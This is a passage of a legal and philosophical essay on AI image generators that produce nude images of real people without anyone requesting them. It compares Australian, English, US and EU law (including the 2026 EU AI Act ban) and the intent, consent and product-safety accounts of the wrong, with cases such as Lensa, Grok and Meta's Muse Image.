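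Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, also in force, has a lower threshold. It covers anyone who sends, by phone or internet, sexual material showing an adult and who, in the words of then Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus, "knows the person depicted does not consent" or "is reckless" about whether they consent. Under the Criminal Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it without justification. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material.

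The federal offence doesn't cover making an image and keeping it private. The Parliament of Australia's 2024 report on the bill recommended further work on consistent nationwide offences for creating such images. New South Wales has since passed its own law on producing such material, according to Mondaq's *The Offence of Producing or Distributing Deepfake Porn Without Consent in NSW*.

The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women is the narrowest of the four. It requires member states to criminalise certain "intentional conduct", including producing sexual deepfakes and then making them "accessible to the public" without consent, where this is "likely to cause serious harm". Governments have until June 14, 2027 to comply. People can be charged only under the national laws that implement the directive.

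### A birthday card under four laws

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of an adult friend and asks an app for a birthday card with balloons. The app returns a picture of her topless, which she has not agreed to. The example assumes the picture looks like a real photograph, because a cartoon would probably fall outside the English creation offence and the American one. The table shows how the wording of each law would apply to him, depending on what he does next.

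| What the user does | England and Wales | US federal law | Australian federal law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the picture at once | No offence | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Keeps it | No offence | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Repeats the request, knowing what may come out | Offence if he wants another nude; possibly if he is virtually certain to get one | No offence | No offence | No offence |
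| Sends it to one other person | Offence | Doubtful | Offence if he knows she does not consent, or is reckless | Probably no offence |
| Posts it publicly | Offence | Offence if he intends or causes harm | Offence if he knows she does not consent, or is reckless | Doubtful |

He had committed no offence even before he deleted the picture. Deleting it helps him because it shows what he wanted. If he had deliberately made the nude in England, deleting it a minute later would not undo the crime.

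Keeping the picture is a harder case for the intent view. Once the user has seen it, he is choosing to have a topless image of his friend, but none of the four offences covers that choice. English law on images of children handles the problem better. Possession is a crime, but a person has a defence if someone sent him the image unasked and he "did not keep it for an unreasonable time". A similar rule for images of adults would fit the intent view fairly well, because the user's liability would depend on what he did after he knew about the image.

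The hardest variation is the repeated request. If he presses the button again because he hopes for another nude, he intends one and commits the English offence, even though he has typed only a request for balloons. If he presses it again because he still needs a card, an English court can still find intention if a nude was virtually certain and he knew it, a test from the murder case *R v Woollin* (1998). Whether he meets that test depends on how often the app produces nudes and how many pictures it makes at a time.

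In Melissa Heikkilä's Lensa batch, 16 of 100 pictures were topless. If each new picture independently has the same 16% chance of being a nude, a nude is far from certain in one attempt, but the chance of at least one is 83% in ten attempts (1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 0.83) and about 99.999997% in another batch of 100. A man who wants a usable card and knows these odds might therefore lack the necessary intention if the app makes single pictures, but have it if the app sells them by the hundred. His attitude to his friend is the same either way, so a test of intention shouldn't depend on the size of a batch, even though a jury would probably find him innocent or accept his excuse.

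Parliament could have included recklessness, as the Australian law does for sending images. That would make it easier to convict the man who keeps trying, but it would also put at risk of conviction the man who is only trying to restore his friend's clothes in the picture.

The intent view also makes guilt depend on something hard to prove, because the provider's logs would contain the same harmless words in both cases. Prosecutors would have to rely on how many times the user tried, which pictures he opened and which he saved.

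Once he sends the picture to others, it matters much less that it was made by accident. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share intimate images without consent, and that this expressly includes deepfakes. The basic offence requires no malice, but the Act set heavier penalties for people who share an image to cause distress or for sexual gratification. That seems about right, because passing a topless picture of a friend around for a laugh is bad enough to punish, and doing it to humiliate her is worse.

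The American law may not cover a message to a single person, because it doesn't specify whether that counts as publishing. The EU directive probably doesn't cover one either, because one recipient is not the public. It is doubtful whether the directive covers even a public post, because its provision on manipulated images concerns people who appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities", and a topless woman behind a birthday cake is not obviously doing so.

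Some people would send the picture for good reasons, especially to warn the friend. English law allows for a reasonable excuse, and the American Act exempts disclosures reasonably intended to help the person depicted. Others might send it without looking. They would lack the knowledge the American offence requires, and in England they would not have meant to share an intimate image. In Australia they might still be reckless if they knew what the app tended to produce.

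If he asked Grok for the card on X, the nude may be online before he has seen it, so he has not knowingly published it. It is unclear whether leaving it up counts as knowingly publishing it. His friend can at least use the Act's notice-and-removal procedure, which does not depend on what he intended.

### When nobody intended the image

If intent is what makes the wrong, nobody has wronged the friend shown in the first topless picture, even though she never agreed to it. Defenders of the view can accept this. People suffer accidents every day, and it would be unjust to blame someone for each one.

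That answer works for the user, who wanted a card and did not expect the picture, but not for the provider. A company that generates a million cards and knows that one in a thousand will show someone topless can expect a thousand such pictures, even if it can't predict who will be in them. If it releases the app anyway without a reasonable attempt to prevent this, it has knowingly taken a risk with other people's likenesses. That is recklessness on ordinary principles, and a consistent defender of the intent view should say so. The view therefore gives companies less protection than their statements suggest, because it covers only failures they did not know about.

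Proving what a company knew is difficult, since the knowledge may be spread across engineers, complaint handlers and managers. The UK's newest offence avoids much of this problem. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been a crime since June 29, 2026 to make or supply a generator of purported intimate images. Prosecutors need only show that "a reasonable person" would consider that the generator was supplied for that use, not that the supplier intended it. A supplier has a defence if it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who consented to or connived in the offence are also liable.

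This offence clearly suits nudification apps. It fits a birthday card app less well, because a reasonable person would hardly say it was supplied for making nudes, at least until many people had complained. Australian law might apply to the provider on a different basis, because the company's own server sends the picture to the user. A company that knew its app often undressed people could arguably be reckless about whether they consented, though that would be a very unusual prosecution.

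Criminal law need not address every harm, because civil law can make companies liable for harm they did not intend. Courts can make a carmaker pay for a crash caused by faulty brakes whether or not it wanted them to fail. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and product liability can apply even when they did. Consumer law can hold them to what they said about their safeguards. The law can consistently reserve prison for people who chose to do wrong and still make companies pay for the damage their products cause.

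It is less clear that civil law would help the woman on the card. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products marketed after December 9, 2026, but they compensate psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so embarrassment and anger would not qualify. In the United States, the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue for at least $150,000, but only if the defendant "knowingly" produced, distributed or solicited the image, or held it in order to distribute it. Civil liability would then also depend on the defendant's mental state, and the first output would again be excluded.

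A provider may also try to pass the cost on to the user. xAI has argued that deliberate users are to blame, but in its Texas lawsuit it relies on a clause in its terms that makes users cover its losses from any claim "in any way related to" their use of the service or their outputs. As Techdirt quotes it, the clause applies regardless of what the user intended. If the friend sued xAI over the birthday card, that wording could let the company recover its losses from the man, even though he had only asked for balloons.

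Courts may not enforce it. On August 13, 2026, a federal judge in California held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user clear enough notice of the terms to form a contract, as PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint to bind* reports. That case concerned privacy and venue, but a user facing a bill for a picture he never requested could make the same argument.

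## The view that missing consent is what makes the wrong

The woman on the birthday card never agreed to appear topless. Many feminist legal scholars and some philosophers would say she was injured because she lost control over how she appears in sexual images, whatever the friend who uploaded her photograph intended. On the intent view, nobody wronged her, because he only wanted balloons.

### Losing control of one's own sexual image

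The law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley developed the term "image-based sexual abuse" partly because they disliked "revenge porn", which describes a motive. Hackers who steal an actress's private photographs, for example, are not taking revenge on her. In *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, McGlynn and Rackley also warn lawmakers against assuming that perpetrators want sexual gratification.

In *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'* (2017), McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton place these acts on a continuum, an idea they take from Liz Kelly's 1988 work on sexual violence. Kelly used the word for events that shade into one another and can't easily be separated, and also for events that look different but share a basic character. The continuum of image-based sexual abuse includes upskirting, voyeurism, sexual extortion and "sexualised photoshopping". McGlynn and colleagues want lawmakers to start from what victims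 experience, because a law written around one technique or motive will miss abuse that involves a new one.

An unrequested nude fits the first sense easily, because suggestive presets, euphemistic prompts and users who keep regenerating images fall between an undressing app and a portrait app that sometimes undresses people. It fits the second sense less well. McGlynn and colleagues list five shared features: sexual imagery, a gendered pattern of perpetrators and victims, sexualised harassment, a breach of rights such as dignity and sexual autonomy, and a public tendency to play the abuse down. A headshot app that returns one nude produces sexual imagery and arguably breaches those rights, but nobody is harassing the customer. For Kelly, the shared character was the intrusion, threat and force that men use to control women, and a software fault isn't an attempt to control anyone. The accidental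 nude therefore meets the definition of image-based sexual abuse, but has only some of the features that make "abuse" the right word.

In *Sexual Privacy* (2019), the American law professor Danielle Citron defines the term as the norms that govern access to people's bodies and information about their intimate lives. She argues that control over this access matters because it lets people explore their sexuality, form close relationships by choosing what to reveal, and be seen as more than their "intimate parts". Without it, they may lose jobs and the ability to trust a partner, and these harms fall mostly on women and minorities.

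Some feminists object that protecting nude images implies that women should be ashamed of their bodies. Citron replies that the point is to let each person decide who sees her naked. A woman who happily posts nude photographs of herself can therefore still object to one an app invented.

But an invented nude reveals nothing about the body of the person it depicts, so it is odd to call it an invasion of privacy. The philosopher Claire Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that a fake made from a public photograph only simulates a violation of privacy, since nobody has intruded on the person's affairs. She adds that whether a loss of privacy wrongs someone depends on consent anyway, because people often give up privacy willingly without being wronged. Her disagreement with Citron is thus mostly about whether to call the wrong an invasion of privacy.

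Benn herself argues that an image can be "of" someone either because it looks like her or because it derives from a photograph of her. Resemblance alone may not be enough. In an example she borrows from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a caricature of Winston Churchill but has not made a picture of him, because it has no connection with him. A face-insertion generator normally supplies both the likeness and the connection. If the result is pornography, Benn argues, making it without the person's consent wrongs her, even if it never harms her.

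Benn uses Michael Rea's definition of pornography, under which material counts if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. The intended audience for a LinkedIn portrait is a customer who wants a job, so an unexpected nude of her may fall outside the definition, although Benn thinks that adding explicit material to someone's picture usually turns it into pornography. Benn also suggests that other uses of a person's image need consent, such as advertising a product or illustrating a news story about obesity. Her argument needs to be extended beyond pornography in this way to cover unrequested sexualisation. I see no obstacle to that, because a nude can expose its subject in a way she never authorised, whether or not anyone finds it arousing.

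### Taking motives out of English law

In 2015, England and Wales made it a crime to disclose private sexual images without consent, but only if the discloser intended to distress the person shown. Knowing that the person would probably be distressed was not enough. The older voyeurism offence instead required a motive of sexual gratification.

McGlynn and colleagues criticised both motive requirements because people commit these acts for many reasons, including money, notoriety and bonding with friends. In one Australian case, a man had consensual sex with a woman while a camera streamed it to six people next door without her knowledge. The sentencing judge said her "whole world" had been shattered. The harm did not depend on whether the men wanted arousal, a laugh or her humiliation. Motive requirements also invite excuses, such as one English defendant's claim that his secret filming was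 part of a photographic project.

In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive, and more serious offences for people who did so to humiliate someone or for sexual gratification. Parliament adopted this structure for sharing in the Online Safety Act 2023. The argument about whether motive should matter then resumed over creating images. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill based on consent in September 2024, and Parliament eventually dropped the motive requirement from the government's draft.

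I think the campaigners were right that a person's protection shouldn't depend on proving which of several bad reasons the offender had. The best argument for keeping that requirement is that criminal law should reserve its heaviest labels for malice, and that a foolish 18-year-old is not a blackmailer. But courts can reflect that difference in the sentence, and a graded set of offences can reflect it in the label.

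What they won does not help the woman on the birthday card, though, because the creation offence still requires a deliberate act. English law now roughly holds that motives are irrelevant but deliberate choice is essential, which is a consistent position. On the consent view, however, she has a complaint even if nobody chose to make the picture.

### What a person agrees to

People consent to particular things. A patient who agrees to surgery on her knee has not agreed to surgery on her hip. Similarly, Benn argues that someone who agrees to have sex has not agreed to a recording of it.

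James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, gives a more extreme example. A pornographic actor has performed a scene that anyone can watch. Someone re-enacts it frame by frame with a body double and inserts the actor's face. The fake shows nothing that the actor didn't do and publish, but Kirkpatrick argues that it still wrongs him because he agreed to one performance, not to the use of his face to make another. If his consent doesn't cover a copy of his own scene, a woman who uploads selfies for a business portrait has certainly not consented to being shown nude.

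Avatar packs are a harder case because the customer wants pictures that surprise her, so she can't approve each one in advance. She must instead be agreeing to a range of pictures. The sensible limits of that range are what the app advertises and what an ordinary customer would expect from it. A fantasy warrior with bare arms falls within those limits, but a nude does not, especially when the provider's own terms forbid nude uploads. If she chooses a swimsuit style, she extends the range to swimsuits.

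Warning users does little to supply the missing consent. Lensa's maker said it had told users about the potential content, but knowing about a risk is different from agreeing to the result. A pedestrian who knows that some drivers run red lights has not consented to being hit by one. A user would have consented if the app had asked her, just before generating the pictures, whether they could include nudity, and she had said yes.

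Companies often rely on their terms of service for consent. Benn gives two reasons why accepting those terms is not consent to sexual images. First, users rarely understand what they are accepting and often can't realistically refuse, so their agreement doesn't count as consent under most serious theories. Second, sexual consent has stricter rules than other kinds. A relative can sometimes authorise an operation on an unconscious patient, but can't authorise pornography of her. By the same reasoning, a person can't give a company a "blank cheque" to make sexual images of her in future.

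The rule against consenting for someone else matters when users upload photographs of other people. Google requires users of its try-on tool to have permission before they do this. A friend who agrees to be shown in a virtual coat has agreed only to that use. The user can't extend the permission by accepting Google's terms, and a ticked box would record only the user's claim that the friend agreed.

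Not every edit needs explicit consent. People often brighten holiday photographs of their friends without wronging them. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) uses a looser test that suits such cases, under which a deepfake can be acceptable without consent if the person's disapproval is not known, foreseeable or probable. That test is too loose for sexual images. These should require the person's actual agreement, because an offender would otherwise say he thought she wouldn't mind.

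### Meta's Muse Image

When Meta launched Muse Image on July 7, 2026, it let people generate pictures of Instagram users by tagging them, and it treated a public profile as permission. Tubefilter's *Meta's latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) quotes Meta's suggestions, including event invitations and personalised graphics. Meta excluded private accounts and those of people under 18. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, it included every other account unless the owner opted out, and it didn't notify people when somebody generated a picture of them.

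Silence can count as consent. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none, she can go ahead, because everyone heard the question and could easily have answered it. Meta's spokesperson said that adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks", which makes objecting easy but doesn't ensure that people know there is something to object to. Someone who had not heard about the feature could not have meant anything by leaving the setting alone.

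People who made their profiles public had let strangers look at their photographs, but had not given them permission to generate new ones. Kirkpatrick likewise argues that putting a picture online does not grant "blanket permission for any use". Many Instagram photographs also show friends and relatives, and an account holder can't consent on their behalf.

Critics wanted an opt-in instead of an opt-out. Dawn's *Meta is ditching its AI image generation feature after widespread backlash* (2026) reports that the talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called anything less than a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, saying that it had "missed the mark". The company also said that it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but an opt-out gives control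 only to people who know about it.

The law firm CMS points out in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether Meta would delete existing pictures of someone who opted out. If Meta kept them, withdrawing consent stopped new pictures but gave the person no control over the old ones.

Meta had also said that the tool had protections against sexual, violent and defamatory images of real people. Such protections are valuable, but they concern what the pictures show, while the critics were asking who had authorised the pictures. The two problems need separate solutions, because even a perfect filter would not have given Meta anyone's permission. Requiring people to opt in would not have prevented unrequested nudes either, even though a woman who opted in so that friends could put her on party invitations would have agreed only to that use.

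Consent theorists would disagree about whether a harmless party invitation wrongs the woman pictured if she never opted in. Kirkpatrick believes that people have a right against the "algorithmic conscription" of their identity, so an unauthorised invitation violates it even if the picture is flattering. Benn's argument covers pornography and perhaps a few other sensitive uses. Under de Ruiter's test, the answer depends on whether the woman would object. I find Kirkpatrick's position too strict for invitations, but all three would condemn a company that treated a public profile as permission to generate a nude.

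### An image that nobody sees

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman imagined a case that separates consent from nearly everything else. A posts ordinary videos of herself, and B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that B can't show the video to anyone. Öhman thinks most people would still believe that B does something wrong. But most people also accept private sexual fantasies, and Öhman finds it hard to see why turning a fantasy into a video should make a moral difference, as John Danaher explains on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020). Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma".

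Öhman's own solution does not rely on consent. He concludes that the video, considered in isolation, is no worse than the fantasy, but that the practice as a whole is wrong because it helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Kirkpatrick replies that if B's victim were a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still think that B had wronged him, so gender inequality can't be the whole explanation.

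Kirkpatrick argues instead that some acts wrong people without harming them. A trespasser wrongs a homeowner even if he damages nothing. If a man owes his friend £50 and the friend forges a cheque for exactly that sum, the friend has still wronged him by usurping his authority to sign. Kirkpatrick considers a deepfake a forgery of this kind because it uses data from a real face to make an object in the world, whereas a fantasy stays in the mind.

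The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick quotes, doubt that making such a video and keeping it private is inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick concedes that the two sides have conflicting intuitions and have reached a stalemate, and says his account is for people who already think the private video is wrong.

De Ruiter's argument often helps where this debate stalls, because it concerns how a person appears to herself and others. She holds that faces and voices are central to identity, and that people have a right not to be portrayed realistically in ways they would object to. Women who discovered deepfakes of themselves described a desperate urge to say "That's not me!" She writes that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its target "even if nobody other than the target were to see it". Many avatar customers are in that position when they open a batch of portraits alone and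 find a nude among them. Her argument does not settle Öhman's case, in which the target never sees anything.

Öhman's B also wanted pornography, whereas a portrait app has no desires. The app might generate a nude of a customer by accident, which a nudity classifier (a model that detects sexual images) blocks and the server deletes within a second. Kirkpatrick thinks the wrong lies in making the image, not in viewing it, so his view seems to imply that the app's provider has wronged the customer. A company with an excellent filter might then wrong thousands of people a day even though nobody sees the images.

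I don't think an image that an app produces by mistake and then discards wrongs anyone, and Kirkpatrick's own reasons don't really support the view that it does. He argues that a private deepfake expresses domination and disregard because its maker acts as if he were entitled to another person's likeness. A discarded image expresses neither. But if the server stores the image, employees or hackers may see it later, and the customer has lost some of the control that Citron describes.

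### Accidents and attacks

The most common objection to the consent view is that it treats an accident and an attack as the same wrong. The woman on the birthday card did not consent, and neither did a woman whose colleague ran her photograph through an undressing app. If consent is all that matters, the two men have wronged these women in the same way, which seems absurd.

Defenders of the view can reply that someone can be wronged without anyone being to blame. In English civil law, a walker who crosses a neighbour's field because he honestly mistook the boundary has still trespassed. Nobody would call him wicked, but he owes it to the neighbour to leave once he knows and to pay for any crops he has trampled. Similarly, the man with the birthday card isn't to blame for the nude, but he owes it to his friend to delete it and not show it to anyone.

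This view also explains why he can't just keep the picture, which was hard to explain on the intent view. Keeping it continues something he now knows she never agreed to.

The consent view can also answer the objection that a deliberate attack seems worse in itself, not only more blameworthy. Benn answers a similar objection about sexual deepfakes of children and adults by arguing that two acts can be wrong for the same reason without being equally bad. Missing consent can explain why both women have a complaint, while contempt, planning and threats make the colleague's act much worse. Whether victims experience the two acts so differently is a question for survivor research.

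De Ruiter goes further and treats intent as a separate test. She imagines a politician who agrees to let his campaign team commission a fake recording of him insulting a minority, to stir up ethnic tension and win votes. The recording is still wrong, even though he consented to it and everyone knows it is fake. Consent settles whether the person depicted has a complaint, but not every other question about whether a fake is wrong.

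A harder problem is that a wrong needs someone who committed it. If lightning burns down a house, the owner has suffered a misfortune, but nobody has wronged her. A critic could say the same about a nude image that an app produces by accident. Gareth Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, discusses a *Star Trek* story that falls between a misfortune and a wrong. An engineer asks the ship's computer to simulate a colleague he has never met, so that she can help him with a technical problem. The computer adds personal information and warm responses, he encourages it, and he becomes attracted to the simulation. The real woman is angry when she discovers it. Young attributes the result to both the engineer's choices and the computer's behaviour.

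The man with the birthday card contributed much less than the engineer, since he asked for balloons and encouraged nothing. But the nude still resulted from people's decisions, unlike a lightning strike. A company chose the model, decided how to test and filter it, and used a photograph of a woman to generate a sexual image that she had not authorised. If anyone owed it to her to prevent that image, it was the company, which had never asked her permission and probably didn't know who she was.

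## The view that an unsafe product is the wrong

Some critics see an app that turns ordinary photographs into nudes as a faulty product, like a kettle that gives one customer in a thousand an electric shock. They care much less about what the user intended or agreed to. The kettle's manufacturer is at fault even though it meant no harm, because it should have found the problem before selling the kettle. The company behind the birthday card app never asked the woman's permission, but it could have found out how often its app undressed people.

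### A foreseeable output is a design choice

Even on the intent view, a company is reckless if it knows that its app produces nudes and makes no reasonable attempt to prevent them. The product view also condemns a company that never measures how often this happens, and so chooses not to know. The rate depends on the model, its training data, the default settings and the filters, and the provider chooses or accepts all of these.

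Only the provider can properly measure how often an app produces nudes. Suppose one picture in a thousand is a nude. A user who makes 20 pictures has a 98% chance of seeing none (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98) and will reasonably conclude that the app is safe. If the app's customers make a million pictures a month, about a thousand will be nudes, and the provider could count them. Outsiders have to rely on small tests. Lensa's maker would not even tell Polygon how many avatars its app had produced.

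The provider is also the only party that can prevent these pictures without giving up the app. A user can reword a request or stop uploading photographs of friends, but can't retrain the model or check a picture before it appears. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Here that is almost certainly the provider. If one picture in a thousand came out nude, and a check that never missed cost a full cent per picture, preventing each nude would cost $10. The woman on the card could have protected herself only by making sure none of her friends had a photograph of her.

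Clare McGlynn took this position in August 2025, after a reporter for The Verge received a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design," she told the BBC. "By design" could mean that xAI wanted sexist results, or that its decisions made them likely. The first claim would be hard to prove because it is about motive. The second is enough for the product view, and it requires only that xAI offered a "spicy" setting for videos of people, could have found out what the setting produced, and released it anyway.

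The view has more trouble with rare failures. A company could take every sensible precaution and its app might still return one nude in ten million pictures. By ordinary standards the product is not defective, so on this view the woman in that picture has no complaint, even though she, like the woman on the birthday card, never agreed to it. The law could make even a careful company pay for every such picture, as it often does when a single item leaves the factory with a fault. That would compensate her without showing that anyone had wronged her. The product view explains very well why a careless company is to blame, but the consent view better explains why the woman has been wronged.

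### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

In the last week of December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly under the original photographs.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of large platforms, collected about 50,000 requests to Grok and 20,000 of the images it generated between December 25 and January 1. The group classified the images with an AI model and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images appeared to show women in minimal clothing. Around 2% of the images appeared to show someone aged 18 or under.

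These figures make the scale clear enough, but they measure what was in the pictures, not exactly how many people Grok wronged. Some of the women may have been imaginary or may have requested the pictures themselves, and an AI model's guess at a person's age is unreliable near 18.

Users had asked for most of these images, often using words such as "put", "remove" and "bikini". This is strong evidence that xAI released a tool that would sexualise strangers on request, but very weak evidence about how often Grok did so unasked.

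It also showed how much control the company had. On January 9, X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised images of real people in February and March, so the change was far from complete. But since the company was able to announce the change within three weeks, it could have considered it before the launch.

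Regulators drew a similar conclusion. According to Biometric Update, 61 privacy authorities signed a joint statement that expressed concern about image generators built into widely used social media and reminded organisations that develop or use these systems of their duties. The European Union went further and changed its law. Simões (2026), in *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*, presents the new ban as a consequence of the Grok affair.

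### The European Union's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids. The regulation was part of a package meant to simplify the Act, which mostly delayed other obligations. In the final vote, the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release, *AI Act*. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban has applied since December 2.

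The ban in the new point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that create or alter realistic pictures, video, sound or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". A neighbouring point bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

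A company breaks the ban if it sells or offers a system intended to make these images, such as a nudification app. It can also break the ban if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". In that case, the company breaks the ban only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

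The rule for those who use a system is much narrower, covering only "deployers" who use it for the purpose of making the forbidden images. The AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so the ban does not apply to the man with the birthday card. A print shop that made the card for him would be a deployer, but it would not break the ban either, because its purpose was to make a picture with balloons, not a forbidden image.

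The EU in effect uses each of the three views for a different purpose. It defines a forbidden image by the lack of consent. Liability then depends on intent for a business that uses the tool, and on the safety of the product for an ordinary provider.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The AI Office supervises systems built into the largest platforms, so it is responsible for Grok on X. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

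Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small app company with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. That is a serious sum for an honest start-up, but an operator who earns most of his money from undressing people in photos might treat it as a business expense.

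On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. It did not ask about apps that undress people by mistake.

### Does the ban cover a nude that nobody requested?

It does, if the nude is realistic and the provider could have foreseen and prevented it. The wording on providers doesn't mention what the user asked for. It starts from the system's design and training, which are also the reason an app turns one portrait in a thousand into a nude.

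The exception for accidental generation in the regulation's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, excuses only users, though providers might cite it too. After discussing people who use AI systems for lawful purposes, European Union lawmakers added "nor does it cover accidental generation or manipulation of such content". Here, "it" refers to the prohibition on *use*. The same sentence protects a lawful user even when the system lacks safeguards "that should have been put in place by the provider", so lawmakers evidently had in mind an innocent user with a defective product.

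Short summaries of the ban are a poor guide on this point. The European Parliament said that companies could not market these systems "unless they come with adequate technical safeguards". That leaves out the condition that the images be foreseeable and reproducible, and wrongly suggests that safeguards could excuse a tool made for undressing people without their consent. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two negotiators, said that nudification apps impact people "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them", but the law also applies to companies with no such purpose.

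The word "reproducible" may cause more argument than "foreseeable". A provider could claim that a random failure is not reproducible, since the same photograph and request may give an ordinary portrait next time. But an authority can still reproduce the rate of failure. At one nude in a thousand, 3,000 test portraits would produce at least one nude about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). At the 16% rate in Melissa Heikkilä's Lensa batch, 18 portraits would give about the same chance (1 − 0.84^18 ≈ 0.96). The provider can usually reproduce the picture itself, because a diffusion model given the same starting noise, photograph and text will return practically the same image.

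The ban also helps people who use an app on their own photographs, because accepting a portrait app's terms is hardly specific, informed and explicit consent to a nude.

A bigger limitation is the definition of intimate parts, which covers the genitals, pubic area and anus, as well as exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The recitals exclude cartoonish bodies and pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are not revealed. The table applies this definition to the cases described so far, all of which happened before the ban or are imaginary.

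| Output | Within the EU definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The topless woman on the birthday card | Yes | Realistic, identifiable and exposed |
| Grok's topless video of Taylor Swift | Yes | The ban doesn't require an uploaded photograph |
| Lensa's topless avatars | Depends on the style | Cartoonish bodies are outside it |
| Georgie Purcell's bare midriff | No | A midriff is not an intimate part |
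| The bra added to Elizabeth Laraki's photograph | No | Her breasts were not exposed |
| Breasts that Google's tool added under a T-shirt | No | The body changed but remained covered |
| Most of Grok's bikini pictures | No | Swimwear normally covers the listed parts |

The pictures in the last row prompted the ban, yet if Grok did the same thing today, many of the women in AI Forensics' sample would have no claim under the ban. The English law on sharing would at least cover the pictures of women in underwear, though usually not those in bikinis.

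The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day it began to apply and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027. The final version could specify how often a failure must occur before it counts as reproducible. But it can't settle the question, because the guidelines don't bind the courts.

### "Reasonable" safeguards and a rushed law

Companies can fairly complain that nobody has told them what a reasonable safeguard is. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images. The recitals are more lenient, requiring only state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If an app makes a million portraits a month and one in a thousand would be a nude without a filter, a filter that catches 95% of the nudes still lets through 50 a month. That is a large reduction, but it might not count as reliable prevention.

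The recitals list examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking certain prompts, and classifying pictures before the user sees them. Several of these are useless against unrequested nudes, because a request for balloons contains nothing for the model to refuse or a prompt filter to block. A company could therefore have most of the listed safeguards and still be unprepared for them.

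The usual reply is that safety law has always used words like "reasonable". Carmakers and toy manufacturers have followed such rules for decades, and a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. This reply is convincing for obvious failures. Stability AI claimed in 2022 that its model came with a safety filter and that Lensa did not appear to use it. If a company left out a filter supplied with its model today, no authority would need a precise threshold to conclude that its safeguards were inadequate. Borderline cases are harder, and in those cases a company can now face a large fine under guidance that is still a draft.

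European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, blames the process for such problems. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and other organisations, points out that Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for a yearly review of the list of banned practices. Lawmakers instead put the ban into a simplification package, without a proper impact assessment or consultation of the communities affected. AlgorithmWatch, which signed the paper, had been more positive in April. Its brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) welcomed the planned ban as an important step, provided that it did not apply to legitimate uses.

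The speed caused problems, as the late guidelines show. But Article 112 would only have led to a Commission proposal, which Parliament and the governments would then have had to negotiate in the normal way. People would have kept making these images in the meantime. Whether a better text would have justified a year or more of delay depends on how bad this one is.

EDRi believes the regulation is too broad. It fears companies will remove lawful material, including consensual adult content and information about sexual health. The regulation exempts images that the person explicitly agreed to. But a company that can't easily verify consent may find it simpler to block every nude, so the exemption will help sex workers and artists less than it seems to. The danger is much smaller for a headshot app, because its customers don't want nudity.

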